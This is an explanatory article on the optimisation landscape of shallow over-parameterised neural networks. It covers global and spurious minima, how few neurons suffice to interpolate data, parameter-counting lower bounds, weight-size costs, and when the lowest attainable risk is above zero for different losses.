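# Zero training loss in shallow over-parameterised networks, and the gap between local and global minima

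## What are empirical risk, global minima and local minima?

A neural network is a function whose output depends on an input and on a list of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a programmer collects examples, each an input paired with the output it should produce (its label), and runs an algorithm that changes the parameters step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to the labels. The training loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels, so training is a search for parameters that make it small. Mathematicians can study how low the loss can go and where the search can stop before reaching that value. For networks with one layer of neurons between input and output, and with more parameters than examples, the lowest possible loss is often exactly zero, but the search can still stop at a higher loss.

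### The network and its risk

A shallow network has one hidden layer. For an input x with d coordinates it computes

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to m.

Each of the m terms is a hidden neuron, and m is the width of the network. Neuron j forms a weighted sum of the input's coordinates with its hidden weights wⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ (the bias), and passes the result through a fixed function σ, the activation. The output weight vⱼ sets how much the neuron contributes to the total. Each neuron has d + 2 parameters, so the network has m(d + 2). Many papers leave out the biases to save notation. This loses little, because one can append a constant coordinate 1 to every input and use its weight as the bias.

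Three activations matter most here. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The identity, σ(t) = t, returns its input unchanged, and a network that uses it is called a linear network. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows that an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) followed by another affine map is also affine, so a linear network can compute only affine maps, however wide it is. Theorists still study linear networks because their parameters enter as products of vⱼ and wⱼ, which is enough to make the training problem non-convex.

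Given n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the empirical risk is the loss averaged over them. With squared error it is

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²,

where θ stands for the full list of parameters. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, note that the parameters affect this quantity only through the n outputs at the training inputs. What the network does anywhere else is irrelevant to it. The risk is zero exactly when the network interpolates, that is, when it outputs the given label at every training input. Some authors take half the sum in place of the average, which rescales the landscape and moves none of its minima.

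The population risk is the expected loss on a new example from the distribution that produced the data. A finite sample is not enough to compute it, and it may be large even when the network's empirical risk is zero.

### Minima, saddle points and the infimum

The risk assigns a height to every parameter setting θ, which is why researchers speak of a loss landscape. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual definitions. A global minimum is a setting whose risk is no higher than that of any other setting. A local minimum is a setting whose risk is no higher than that of any other setting in some small neighbourhood, and it is strict if every other setting in the neighbourhood has higher risk. A critical point is a setting where the gradient, the vector of slopes along all the parameters, is zero. A saddle point is a critical point that is neither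 a local minimum nor a local maximum.

Sun and colleagues illustrate these terms with the function (1 − vw)², the risk of a one-neuron linear network without bias on a single example with input 1 and label 1. The gradient is zero along the curve vw = 1 and at the origin. Every point on the curve has risk zero and is a global minimum, though not a strict one, since moving along the curve leaves the risk unchanged. At the origin the risk is 1. Setting v = w = 0.1 lowers it to 0.9801, while v = 0.1 and w = −0.1 raises it to 1.0201, so the origin is a saddle point.

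ReLU networks have a similar redundancy in every neuron. Multiplying wⱼ and bⱼ by a positive number c and dividing vⱼ by c leaves the function unchanged, so no minimum of a ReLU network is strict when all the weights are free. A proof that a ReLU network has no *strict* bad minima may therefore exclude nothing. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) removes this redundancy by describing each neuron through a direction of length one and a single multiplier, and only then distinguishes strict minima from flat ones.

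A spurious local minimum is a local minimum that is not global. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, call it sub-optimal or bad, and they mention an example with one weight, the loss (1 − ReLU(w))². This loss reaches its global minimum of zero at w = 1. It is flat for negative w, where it always equals 1, so every negative w is a spurious local minimum.

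Two training examples in the plane give a more varied landscape. *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks, Part 1* (2020) considers a single ReLU neuron with no bias and an output weight of 1, where the target output is 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The mean squared error is then ½(1 − ReLU(w₁))² + ½(1 − ReLU(w₂))². When both weights are negative, the neuron outputs 0 on both examples, and the landscape is a plateau at height 1. When w₂ is negative and w₁ = 1, the neuron fits the first example but outputs 0 on the second, which gives a half-line of spurious minima at height ½. Exchanging the weights gives another such half-line. The global minimum is the single point (1, 1), at height 0.

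Sometimes the risk has no global minimum. If the sigmoid replaces ReLU in the one-weight case, the risk is (1 − sigmoid(w))², which keeps falling as w grows. Its infimum, or greatest lower bound, is zero, but no value of w attains it. *Best k-layer neural network approximations* (Lim, Michałek and Qi, 2019) shows that this can happen with ReLU too. It constructs six training examples with two-dimensional labels for which a network of two hidden neurons can approach the infimum only by letting its weights grow without bound. With a single output, as in the formula above, shallow ReLU networks attain a global minimum on every finite data set, according to the literature review in *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (Kassing, 2026), though the risk at that minimum may still be above zero.

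### Over-parameterised, narrow and wide

A network is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than there are training examples. It can have far fewer neurons than examples, because each neuron carries d + 2 parameters, where d is the number of coordinates in each example. With n examples, the number of parameters passes n at a width of about n/(d + 2), or roughly n/d when d is large. For 10,000 examples with 100 coordinates each, a network of width 99 has 10,098 parameters and is therefore over-parameterised. A network with as many neurons as examples has 1,020,000 parameters.

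"Over-parameterised" often means a width of at least n, and sometimes a large power of n. *When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also counts some narrower networks as over-parameterised. It calls a network narrow if its width lies between n/d and n, and adds that "narrow but still overparameterized" would be the exact description. *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (2017) likewise starts the over-parameterised regime where n is much smaller than the width times d. Because the two thresholds can differ by a factor of d, readers of a theorem about over-parameterised networks have to check which one it uses.

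The larger threshold, m = n, is the smallest width at which training the output weights alone can fit any labels. The feature matrix Φ, with n rows and m columns, contains the hidden neurons' outputs on the training inputs. The network's outputs on the training set are Φv, where v is the list of output weights. If Φ has rank n, which requires at least n neurons, the equation Φv = y has a solution for any labels y, and the hidden weights need no training. A network with n neurons or more is called wide for this reason. Below that width, the columns of Φ span too small a space to include most label vectors, so the hidden weights have to adapt to the labels.

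Having enough parameters does not by itself guarantee a fit. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the counter-example of a function with many parameters whose output depends on only a few of them. Similarly, a linear network can have far more parameters than there are examples, but the function it computes has only d + 1 coefficients. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, use parameter counting to argue that about n/d neurons is the best one can hope for. They show that ReLU networks with on the order of n/d neurons suffice for inputs in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them.

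Teacher–student studies use "over-parameterised" in another sense. In these studies, a fixed network, the teacher, produces the labels, and the researcher trains a second network, the student, to reproduce them. Zimmermann and colleagues call the student over-parameterised when it has more neurons than the teacher. They work with the population risk, so there is no finite number of examples to compare the network's size with. Zero risk is always possible in this setup, because the student's weights can be set to match the teacher's, with the extra neurons switched off.

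### Three questions and two kinds of error

Three questions should be kept separate, because answering one rarely answers another: whether any parameter setting brings the empirical risk to zero, whether every local minimum is global, and whether training reaches a global minimum.

In the one-weight ReLU case, the risk can reach zero but also has spurious minima, so whether training succeeds depends on the starting weight. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. From a positive w it moves towards 1, but from a negative w it never moves, because the slope is zero. By contrast, fitting a straight line by least squares to three points that do not lie on a line gives a single minimum that is easy to find, but the risk there is above zero. In the sigmoid case there is no bad minimum where gradient descent could get stuck, but the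 risk only slowly approaches a value that it never reaches.

The literature conflates these questions. Zhang and colleagues observe that earlier papers on narrow networks proved that critical points of a certain kind have zero risk, without asking whether a setting with zero risk exists. If none does, such a theorem is only vacuously true. The success of gradient descent on networks of practical size is equally compatible with all their local minima being global and with bad minima that training happens to miss. Golikov (2020) remarks in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* that this success makes it tempting to suppose the former, and adds that even where all local minima are global, nothing follows about how long gradient descent takes.

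Keeping the questions apart also makes it possible to divide up the training loss. Suppose that training stops at a setting θ̂. Then

R(θ̂) = inf R + (R(θ̂) − inf R).

The first term is the expressive error, the lowest risk the network can reach or approach with any parameters. The bracket is the optimisation error, the amount by which the risk at the end of training exceeds the expressive error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also measures optimisation error from the infimum, so the definition still works when no global minimum exists.

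The loss curve of a training run shows only the sum of the expressive error and the optimisation error. Zhang and colleagues report that the training error gets markedly worse as they reduce the network's width, which could result from either a less expressive network or a harder optimisation problem. A proof that the smaller network can still interpolate the data would show that the expressive error is zero and all of the remaining loss is optimisation error. In the example with two inputs in the plane, a run that ends on the half-line at height ½ has an expressive error of 0 and an optimisation error of ½.

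Sun and colleagues further divide the optimisation error into two parts. The first arises because the run stopped early or failed to settle, and more steps might remove it. The second is the height, above the global minimum, of the point where the algorithm would settle if it ran forever. Spurious local minima contribute to this second part, and running the same algorithm for longer from the same start will not reduce it.

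The analysis so far does not cover new data. Jiao and colleagues bound how far a network's population risk exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Their bound is the sum of three terms: the approximation error, which is how far the best network in the class falls short on the whole distribution; the optimisation error; and twice the statistical error, which is the largest gap between empirical and population risk over the class. Interpolation reduces the optimisation error to zero but does not change the other two errors.

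### A three-point example

One small data set will serve throughout. It has three inputs on the line, −1, 0 and 1, with labels 1, 0 and 1, and the risk is the mean squared error:

R = ⅓ [(1 − f(−1))² + f(0)² + (1 − f(1))²].

Two ReLU neurons fit it exactly when their hidden weights are 1 and −1, their output weights are both 1, and they have no biases, which gives f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | f(x) | label |
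|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|. This follows from an identity used by Zimmermann and colleagues, ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z, because the linear parts cancel when the same expression for −z is added. The risk is therefore zero, and since a mean of squares cannot be negative, this setting is a global minimum. Whether the same landscape also contains spurious minima depends on how the nonlinear activations shape it elsewhere.

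The network is over-parameterised, with six parameters for three examples, even though it has two neurons and the rule of thumb n/d gives three. The rule is too coarse here because, with d = 1, the biases and output weights make up most of the parameters. The network is not wide, since it has fewer neurons than examples. Its feature matrix has the columns (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), which happen to add up to the labels (1, 0, 1). With the labels (1, 1, 1), the same hidden weights would fail, because both neurons output zero at the middle input and the network would therefore output zero there for any output weights.

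## How few neurons does a shallow network need to reach zero risk?

A shallow network with n neurons can fit any labels on n distinct inputs. When the inputs have d coordinates and d is large, a small multiple of n/d neurons is enough, and counting parameters shows that exact fitting cannot take many fewer. Researchers call this memorisation. They prove it is possible by constructing suitable weights or showing that such weights exist, so the expressive error is zero. These proofs do not show that training would find the weights.

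### One neuron per example

A hidden neuron with weights w and bias b produces n outputs on the training set,

φ(w, b) = (σ(w·x₁ + b), …, σ(w·xₙ + b)),

and this list is one column of the feature matrix Φ. Bubeck and colleagues reduce the problem to whether such columns, over all choices of w and b, span the whole n-dimensional space. If they do, then some n of them are linearly independent. A network with those n hidden neurons has a feature matrix of rank n and can therefore fit any labels.

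The columns span the space whenever σ is not a polynomial. *Interpolation property of shallow neural networks* gives an explicit proof by contradiction. Suppose the columns do not span. Then there are coefficients c₁, …, cₙ, not all zero, with

Σᵢ cᵢ σ(w·xᵢ + b) = 0 for every w and every b.

Because the inputs are distinct, there is a direction u along which their projections tᵢ = u·xᵢ all differ. (Each pair of inputs rules out only the directions perpendicular to the line joining them.) Now set w = su for a number s, differentiate the equation k times with respect to s, and put s = 0. The result is

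σ⁽ᵏ⁾(b) · Σᵢ cᵢ tᵢᵏ = 0,

where σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative. Since σ is not a polynomial, none of its derivatives is zero everywhere, so for each k some b makes the first factor nonzero. The sum Σᵢ cᵢ tᵢᵏ must therefore vanish for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1. These are n linear equations for the n coefficients, and their matrix, which contains the successive powers of the tᵢ, is a Vandermonde matrix. Such a matrix is invertible when the tᵢ are distinct, so every cᵢ is zero, which contradicts the assumption.

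ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the proof first averages the activation over small shifts of b. The averaged activation is smooth, and the equation still holds for it because the original equation holds for every b.

A direct construction also works for ReLU. The inputs are numbered so that t₁ < … < tₙ, and every neuron has the same hidden weights u. The first neuron's threshold is below t₁, the second's is at t₁, the third's is at t₂, and so on. Neuron j outputs zero on the inputs before the j-th and a positive number from the j-th onwards. The feature matrix is therefore triangular with a positive diagonal, so one can solve for the output weights one at a time. Because the neurons share u, the network has only 2n + d separate parameters. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, credit a shallow ReLU network of that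 size to Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors.

On the three-point data set, with thresholds at −2, −1 and 0, the feature matrix is as follows.

| x | ReLU(x + 2) | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The labels (1, 0, 1) give output weights 1, −2 and 2. The labels (1, 1, 1), which the earlier pair of hidden neurons could not fit, give 1, −1 and 0.

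The condition on σ matters. If σ(t) = t², the network computes a quadratic polynomial in the coordinates of x, however many neurons it has. A quadratic in 20 variables has 231 coefficients, so such a network cannot fit arbitrary labels on 1,000 inputs.

### A few neurons for every d examples

A network with fewer than n neurons has to fit labels with its hidden weights as well.

Eric Baum found a way to do this in 1988 for binary labels. His network uses the threshold activation, which outputs 1 when its argument is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and his inputs are in general position (in the plane, no three on a line). As Bubeck and colleagues retell the construction, it starts with d inputs that have label 1 and the hyperplane u·x = b that passes through them. No other input lies on this hyperplane. For a small enough τ, the slab of points with u·x between b − τ and b + τ therefore contains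 only the chosen d. Two neurons pick out the slab:

1{u·x ≥ b − τ} − 1{u·x ≥ b + τ},

where 1{·} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The difference is 1 on the chosen inputs and 0 on all the others. If label 1 is the rarer label, at most ⌈n/(2d)⌉ slabs cover every input that has it (the brackets mean rounding up). If label 0 is rarer, the slabs go around those inputs instead and one more neuron reverses the answer. The total is at most n/d + 3 neurons.

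A slab of this kind gives all its inputs the same output, which is too crude for real-valued labels. Bubeck and colleagues put a linear function v·x inside the slab and tune its d coefficients to the d labels. They build it from what they call a derivative neuron, which is really a pair of ReLU neurons with slightly different hidden weights:

[ReLU((u + δv)·x − b) − ReLU(u·x − b)] / δ.

For small δ, the expression equals v·x when u·x is above b, because both terms lie on the rising part of ReLU, and zero when u·x is below b, because both terms are zero. These values are exact because ReLU is linear on each side of its kink. δ only has to be small enough that the change δv doesn't move any training input across the kink, which holds if δ|v·xᵢ| < |u·xᵢ − b| for every i.

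The rest of the construction follows Baum. Subtracting a derivative neuron with threshold b + τ from one with threshold b − τ gives a block of four ReLU neurons that outputs v·x on the d inputs in the slab and 0 on every other training input. Fitting the d labels means solving the d equations v·xᵢ = yᵢ for the d unknown entries of v. Dividing the training set into ⌈n/d⌉ groups and adding up their blocks gives a network of 4⌈n/d⌉ neurons that fits every label. This is fewer neurons than one per example only when d is greater than 4.

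The last step has a small gap. Bubeck and colleagues infer from general position that the system has a solution, but their definition allows the hyperplane to pass through the origin. In the plane, for example, the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on a line through the origin, and v·x is always twice as large at the second as at the first, so no v gives both of them the label 1. The gap is easy to fix by adding δc to the bias of the perturbed neuron. This turns v·x into v·x + c, which makes the system solvable without more neurons.

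The hyperplanes do not even have to fit the data. Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, draw g directions w₁, …, w_g at random and keep them fixed. Up to a scale factor, their model is

f(x) = Σₖ (aₖ·x) σ′(wₖ·x),

where σ′ is the derivative of the activation and the vectors aₖ are free. With ReLU, σ′ is a gate that is open on one side of a random hyperplane, and each term is a derivative neuron. The model is linear in its gd free numbers, so fitting n labels is again a linear system. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, and n growing as a power of d, they prove that the system has a solution for all labels, with high probability, once gd exceeds n by a power of log(gd). In their simulations with ReLU and d = 20, the model gained the ability to fit any labels abruptly as gd passed n. For 1,000 examples that means about 50 gates, or 100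 ReLU neurons.

### Smooth activations at width 2n/d

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for certain smooth activations, any even width m of at least 2n/d is enough for zero risk if the inputs are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. The activation must be analytic (equal to its Taylor series near every point), with a bounded slope, infinitely many nonzero Taylor coefficients, and a value of zero only at zero. The hyperbolic tangent meets these conditions, but ReLU does not because it has a kink. Zhang and colleagues also list the sigmoid and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, but neither is ever zero, so the theorem as written does not cover them.

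The proof starts from a network that outputs zero everywhere. Its neurons come in pairs with identical random hidden weights and opposite output weights, so each pair cancels. Next comes the Jacobian, the table of rates at which the n outputs change with the md hidden weights. In its i-th row, neuron j contributes the d entries

vⱼ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

The two neurons of a pair contribute the same entries to the Jacobian with opposite signs, so at most md/2 columns can be independent. The width includes a factor of 2 because md/2 must be at least n. Given that width, Zhang and colleagues pick n of the hidden weights and show that the corresponding n-by-n part of the Jacobian is invertible with probability one. Its determinant is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero.

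The inverse function theorem now guarantees that small changes to those n weights can produce any list of n outputs close enough to the starting outputs, which are all zero. For any labels y, such changes can therefore produce εy for some small ε > 0. The output depends linearly on the output weights, so multiplying them all by 1/ε turns εy into y.

This argument requires the list of outputs to start at zero. Lists near zero point in all directions, so one of them is a multiple of y. Near a nonzero starting list, the reachable outputs all point in roughly the same direction, so rescaling them would not reach most labels. The hidden weights also have to move, if only slightly, whenever there are fewer than n neurons.

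At a critical point, the transpose of the same Jacobian multiplied by the vector of errors is zero. If the Jacobian has rank n, the errors must be zero. So near the starting point, every critical point with nonzero output weights has zero risk. The theorem does not rule out spurious minima further away, and ordinary training can leave this neighbourhood.

Results "of order n/d" can omit large factors. Amit Daniely had shown that stochastic gradient descent can fit almost all of a random set with binary labels at such a width, up to a factor that his notation leaves out. Zhang and colleagues traced that factor through his proof. For the image collection CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, they calculated a requirement of 58 billion neurons, against about 33 from their own theorem. The larger number is mostly due to a loose bound in the proof, which puts a large exponent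 on a logarithmic term. Their printed formula, which simplifies that exponent, gives a width of only a few hundred. Daniely's theorem also shows that training can find suitable weights, whereas the theorem behind the figure of 33 shows only that they exist.

### The parameter-counting floor

To fit arbitrary real labels, a network needs at least as many parameters as there are examples. Yang and Yang give this argument for ReLU networks. With the n inputs fixed, the network maps its P parameters to n outputs. Small changes in the parameters cause at most proportionally small changes in the outputs, and such a map cannot turn a P-dimensional space into a set of higher dimension. The outputs must cover every possible list of labels, and these lists fill an n-dimensional region, so P ≥ n.

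A shallow network without biases has m(d + 1) parameters and therefore needs at least n/(d + 1) neurons, which is 48 when n = 1,000 and d = 20. With ReLU, rescaling makes one parameter per neuron redundant. This leaves md effective parameters in a network without biases, so the minimum rises to 50 neurons. A ReLU network with biases needs at least 48.

For the same n and d, the constructions compare as follows.

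| Construction | Labels | Activation | Neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example | real | any non-polynomial | 1,000 | 22,000 |
| Bubeck and colleagues | real | ReLU | 200 | 4,400 |
| Zhang and colleagues | real | smooth, no biases | 100 | 2,100 |
| Baum | binary | threshold | 51 | 1,122 |
| Floor from counting | real | no biases | 48 | 1,008 |

The lower bound does not apply to Baum's network, because binary labels are easier to fit. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a single threshold neuron can fit random binary labels on almost 2d inputs, or nearly two per weight.

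The lower bound also does not determine how many neurons a particular data set needs. For example, a thousand examples whose labels follow |x| need only two. According to Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, deep networks with too few parameters cannot reach zero loss on generic data, but they can on tightly clustered data if they have enough layers. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, observe that memorisation bounds grow with n because they require a fit for every possible labelling. Their own bound on network size depends instead on the geometry of the data.

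Another exception arises when an approximate fit is good enough. Montanari and Zhong point out that a fixed number of neurons, independent of n, can fit generic data to any chosen accuracy if the activation is "sawlike". For example, suppose a single neuron has an activation σ that repeatedly rises and falls between 0 and 1, and the labels lie in that range. If the inputs are projected to numbers t₁, …, tₙ, the outputs σ(st₁), …, σ(stₙ) cycle at different speeds as s grows. Unless the tᵢ satisfy a linear relation with whole-number coefficients, the outputs eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of labels. They trace a one-dimensional curve that passes near every point of an n-dimensional cube without filling it, so the dimension argument still holds for exact fits.

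The price of this trick is an enormous weight s. To come within ε of every target, the curve must have a length of roughly (1/ε)ⁿ⁻¹. Montanari and Zhong prove that a floor returns once the weights are bounded. They take Gaussian inputs and random labels of +1 and −1, and require the output to have the right sign and a size of at least κ on clearly more than half of the examples. If B bounds the size of the weights, then n can be at most a constant times

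m d log(Bd/κ).

If B and 1/κ are at most polynomial in d, the width must therefore be at least of order n/(d log d). The constant in this bound depends on the activation, which is fixed.

### The price in weight size

The compact ReLU network also has very large weights. Bubeck and colleagues measure their size by the total weight, which is the sum over neurons of the absolute output weight times the length of the vector of hidden weights and bias. They first show that, for some data sets of n unit-length inputs with labels +1 and −1, every ReLU network that gets the mean squared error down to ½ has a total weight of at least √n/8.

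The proof bounds how well a single neuron can match random labels. If a network fits this well, the inner product of its outputs with the labels is at least n/4. The outputs are a weighted sum of neurons, so if the total weight is A, some neuron of weight one must have an inner product of at least n/(4A) with the labels. But when the labels are random signs, even the best such neuron reaches no more than 2√n on average. Therefore n/(4A) ≤ 2√n, so A ≥ √n/8.

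The four-neuron blocks far exceed this level because of the division by δ. Since δv must not carry any training input across the kink, δ has to be smaller when inputs lie closer to the hyperplane. For random inputs on the unit sphere, Bubeck and colleagues estimate that the closest input limits δ to about 1/(n√d). Each block then has a weight of at least order n√d, and the total for n/d blocks is of order n²/√d. For n = 1,000 and d = 20, leaving out constant factors, this is about 224,000, whereas √n is about 32. Montanari and Zhong think gradient-based training is unlikely to produce such a network.

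Random gates reduce the total only to about n√n, or 32,000 in the example. To get close to √n, Bubeck and colleagues had to remove the small δ, which suppressed the higher-order effects of changing a neuron's weights and left only the first-order effect v·x. They instead average over changes av, where a runs over the complex numbers of absolute value one. This cancels every effect except the first-order one, however large v is. ReLU has no suitable extension to complex numbers, so they average with a polynomial activation and then rewrite the polynomial neuron as a mixture of ReLU neurons.

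Their network grows one neuron at a time, each correlated with the remaining error. For unit-length inputs that are nearly perpendicular, the network's total weight is of order √n, apart from logarithmic factors and a dependence on the accuracy. However, the fit is approximate, and the network needs about n/(dε) neurons for an average squared error of ε, where an error above 1 on any one example counts as 1. Zhang and colleagues note that ε = 1/n would take at least n²/d neurons, which is 50,000 in the running example and far more than the wide construction uses. None of these constructions combines an exact fit, a width near n/d and a total weight near √n.

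### What depth changes

Adding layers does not reduce the number of parameters needed to fit arbitrary real labels. A ReLU network with L hidden layers of width W has about W²L parameters, and the same dimension argument applies to it. Yang and Yang conclude that for inputs of fixed dimension, W²L must be of order n, and that this is enough however close together the inputs are.

A network needs fewer parameters when the labels come from a finite list. Dirksen and colleagues describe how the required number fell for inputs that keep a minimum distance from one another. Park and co-authors (2021) were the first to show that fewer parameters than examples suffice, with about d + n^(2/3), and Vardi and co-authors (2022) reduced this to about d + √n, both up to logarithmic factors. Both results use networks with a fixed number of neurons per layer and a depth that grows with n.

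The saving comes from storing many examples in one parameter. Yang and Yang's version projects the inputs to a line and stretches it until any two projected inputs are at least 2 apart, so that each has a different whole-number part. It then divides the sorted inputs into blocks. For each block, the network stores one integer that joins the binary digits of the inputs and another that joins those of the labels. Given an input, the early layers look up the two integers for its block. Later layers extract the digits a few at a time, compare each stored input with the given one, and output the matching input's label. Real-valued labels have no finite string of digits, so the method does not carry over to them.

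Yang and Yang let the width vary as well as the depth. If the inputs lie in the unit ball at distances of at least r, and there are C possible labels, their networks satisfy

W²L² log W ≤ constant × n (log(1/r) + log C).

The bound now depends on the square of the depth, so a deep network of fixed width can fit the data with close to √n parameters. A counting argument also gives lower bounds. A network has to be able to produce all Cⁿ labellings of any n inputs, and its number of parameters limits how many it can produce. When log(1/r) and log C both grow in proportion to log n, the upper and lower bounds match, with W²L² of order n. When the inputs are so close together that log(1/r) is of order n, the number of parameters again has to be of order n.

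These savings appear only for very large n. For 1,000 inputs with 20 coordinates each, two labels and a minimum distance of 0.1 between inputs, Yang and Yang's formulas with their fixed-width settings give a network 29 neurons wide and 496 layers deep. It has roughly 430,000 parameters, and some of the integers it stores are 150 bits long, while a double-precision number holds 53 significant bits. If the inputs are in general position, the shallow ReLU network with 200 neurons fits the same labels with about a hundredth of the parameters.

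## Does the minimum stay at zero for any data and any loss?

A network that can interpolate any labels can bring the squared error to zero. With a different loss or a repeated input in the data, the lowest possible risk may be above zero, and possibly no parameter setting attains it.

### The general fact

Write ℓ(z, y) for the loss on an example with label y when the network outputs z. Let ℓᵢ* be the infimum of ℓ(z, yᵢ) over all outputs z, which is the lowest loss possible on example i taken alone. Suppose the network can produce every list of outputs on the training inputs: for any numbers z₁, …, zₙ, some parameter setting gives f(xᵢ) = zᵢ for all i. Then

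inf R = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ*.

No setting can bring the risk below the average of the ℓᵢ*, because the loss on example i is never below ℓᵢ*. The network can, however, get arbitrarily close to this average. For any ε > 0, each example has an output zᵢ whose loss is at most ℓᵢ* + ε. Some setting produces all these outputs at once, so its risk is at most ε above the average. The proof requires the loss to be bounded below, but not to be convex or even continuous.

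A parameter setting attains this infimum only if the loss on every example equals ℓᵢ*, so a global minimum exists exactly when every example has a best output. Under squared or absolute error, the best output is the label itself and ℓᵢ* = 0, so the minimum is zero whatever the labels are.

### Repeated inputs

A network gives equal inputs equal outputs, so it cannot produce every list of outputs when an input occurs twice. If the data consist of one input with the labels 0 and 1, and the network outputs z there, the mean squared error is

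½[z² + (1 − z)²] = (z − ½)² + ¼.

The loss is never below ¼, and it equals ¼ at z = ½. In a larger data set, the conflict adds less to the average loss. For instance, adding a fourth example with input 0 and label 1 to the three-point data set raises the minimum from 0 to ⅛.

The general fact still applies if we merge the examples that share an input and add their losses. For squared error, the best output is then the average label at that input, and the minimum risk is the mean squared deviation of the labels from these averages. This minimum is zero when examples that share an input also share a label.

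If two inputs are close together but not identical, the minimum is still zero, but reaching it can require large weights. Suppose two inputs at distance δ have the labels 0 and 1. The output must then change by 1 over that distance. Neuron j of a ReLU network can contribute at most |vⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖ δ to the change, so the sum of |vⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖ over all neurons must be at least 1/δ.

### Polynomial activations

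A network with a polynomial activation can be unable to produce some lists of outputs, however wide it is. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, consider neurons without biases that each receive a single number. If the activation is a polynomial with k terms, each column of the feature matrix is a combination of k fixed lists of powers of the inputs, so the matrix has rank at most k. They prove that the rank is exactly the smallest of m, n and k for distinct nonzero inputs and almost all hidden weights.

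With σ(t) = t³ there is only one such list, which is (−1, 0, 1) on the three-point data set. The network's outputs are therefore −c, 0 and c for some number c. The risk is ⅔(1 + c²), so its minimum is ⅔, attained by a network that outputs zero everywhere.

Biases help a cubic network fit more datasets, but not all of them. With biases, the network computes a polynomial of degree at most three, which can fit any three labels but not every set of five. For example, suppose the inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the label is 1 at input 0 and 0 at the other four. The vector of a cubic polynomial's outputs at these inputs is always perpendicular to (1, −4, 6, −4, 1), so the network cannot fit the component of the labels along that direction. The mean squared error is therefore at least 18/175, or about 0.10, at any width.

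### Losses for classification

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With two classes, labels y of +1 and −1, and a network output z, this is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yz)). It is positive for every finite output and tends to zero as yz grows. It is about 0.0067 at yz = 5 and 0.000045 at yz = 10. The infimum is zero, but no parameter setting attains it. Le, Riccietti and Gribonval point out in *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?* (2023) that this happens with a single training example and with any architecture.

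An infimum of zero is also easier to get with the logistic loss than with squared error. If the network's outputs have the correct sign on every example, multiplying the output weights by a large enough number brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The network doesn't need to be able to interpolate arbitrary labels, and even a linear network is enough if the data are linearly separable.

Other classification losses do have minimisers. *Understanding the Loss Surface of Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) uses smooth versions of the hinge loss, such as max(1 − yz, 0) raised to a power. This loss is exactly zero once yz reaches 1 and at least 1 when the sign is wrong, so a network with zero risk classifies every training example correctly.

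Liang and colleagues also warn that a global minimum of the squared error can misclassify examples even when a linear network could separate them. For example, let the inputs be 0, 1, 2 and 10, with label −1 at 0 and +1 at the others. A threshold between 0 and 1 separates the classes, but the least-squares line equals 0.16 at input 0, which has the wrong sign. No example is misclassified when the squared error reaches zero.

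Label smoothing replaces each hard label with a probability distribution over all the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the correct class has a target probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The cross-entropy is lowest when the model outputs exactly these probabilities, so a perfect fit has a training loss of about 0.50, the entropy of the target distribution. Finite logits can reach this minimum because none of the target probabilities is zero.

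| Loss and labels at one input | Lowest average loss | Output that attains it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, label y | 0 | y |
| Squared error, labels 0 and 1 equally often | 0.25 | ½ |
| Logistic, label +1 | 0 | none |
| Logistic, labels +1 and −1 equally often | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0 |
| Smooth hinge, label +1 | 0 | any number from 1 upwards |
| Cross-entropy, ten classes, smoothing 0.1 | 0.50 | probabilities 0.91 and nine times 0.01 |

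Under the logistic loss, contradictory labels for the same input raise the infimum above zero. But they give that input a finite best output, which it would lack if its labels agreed.

### The entropy floor in next-token prediction

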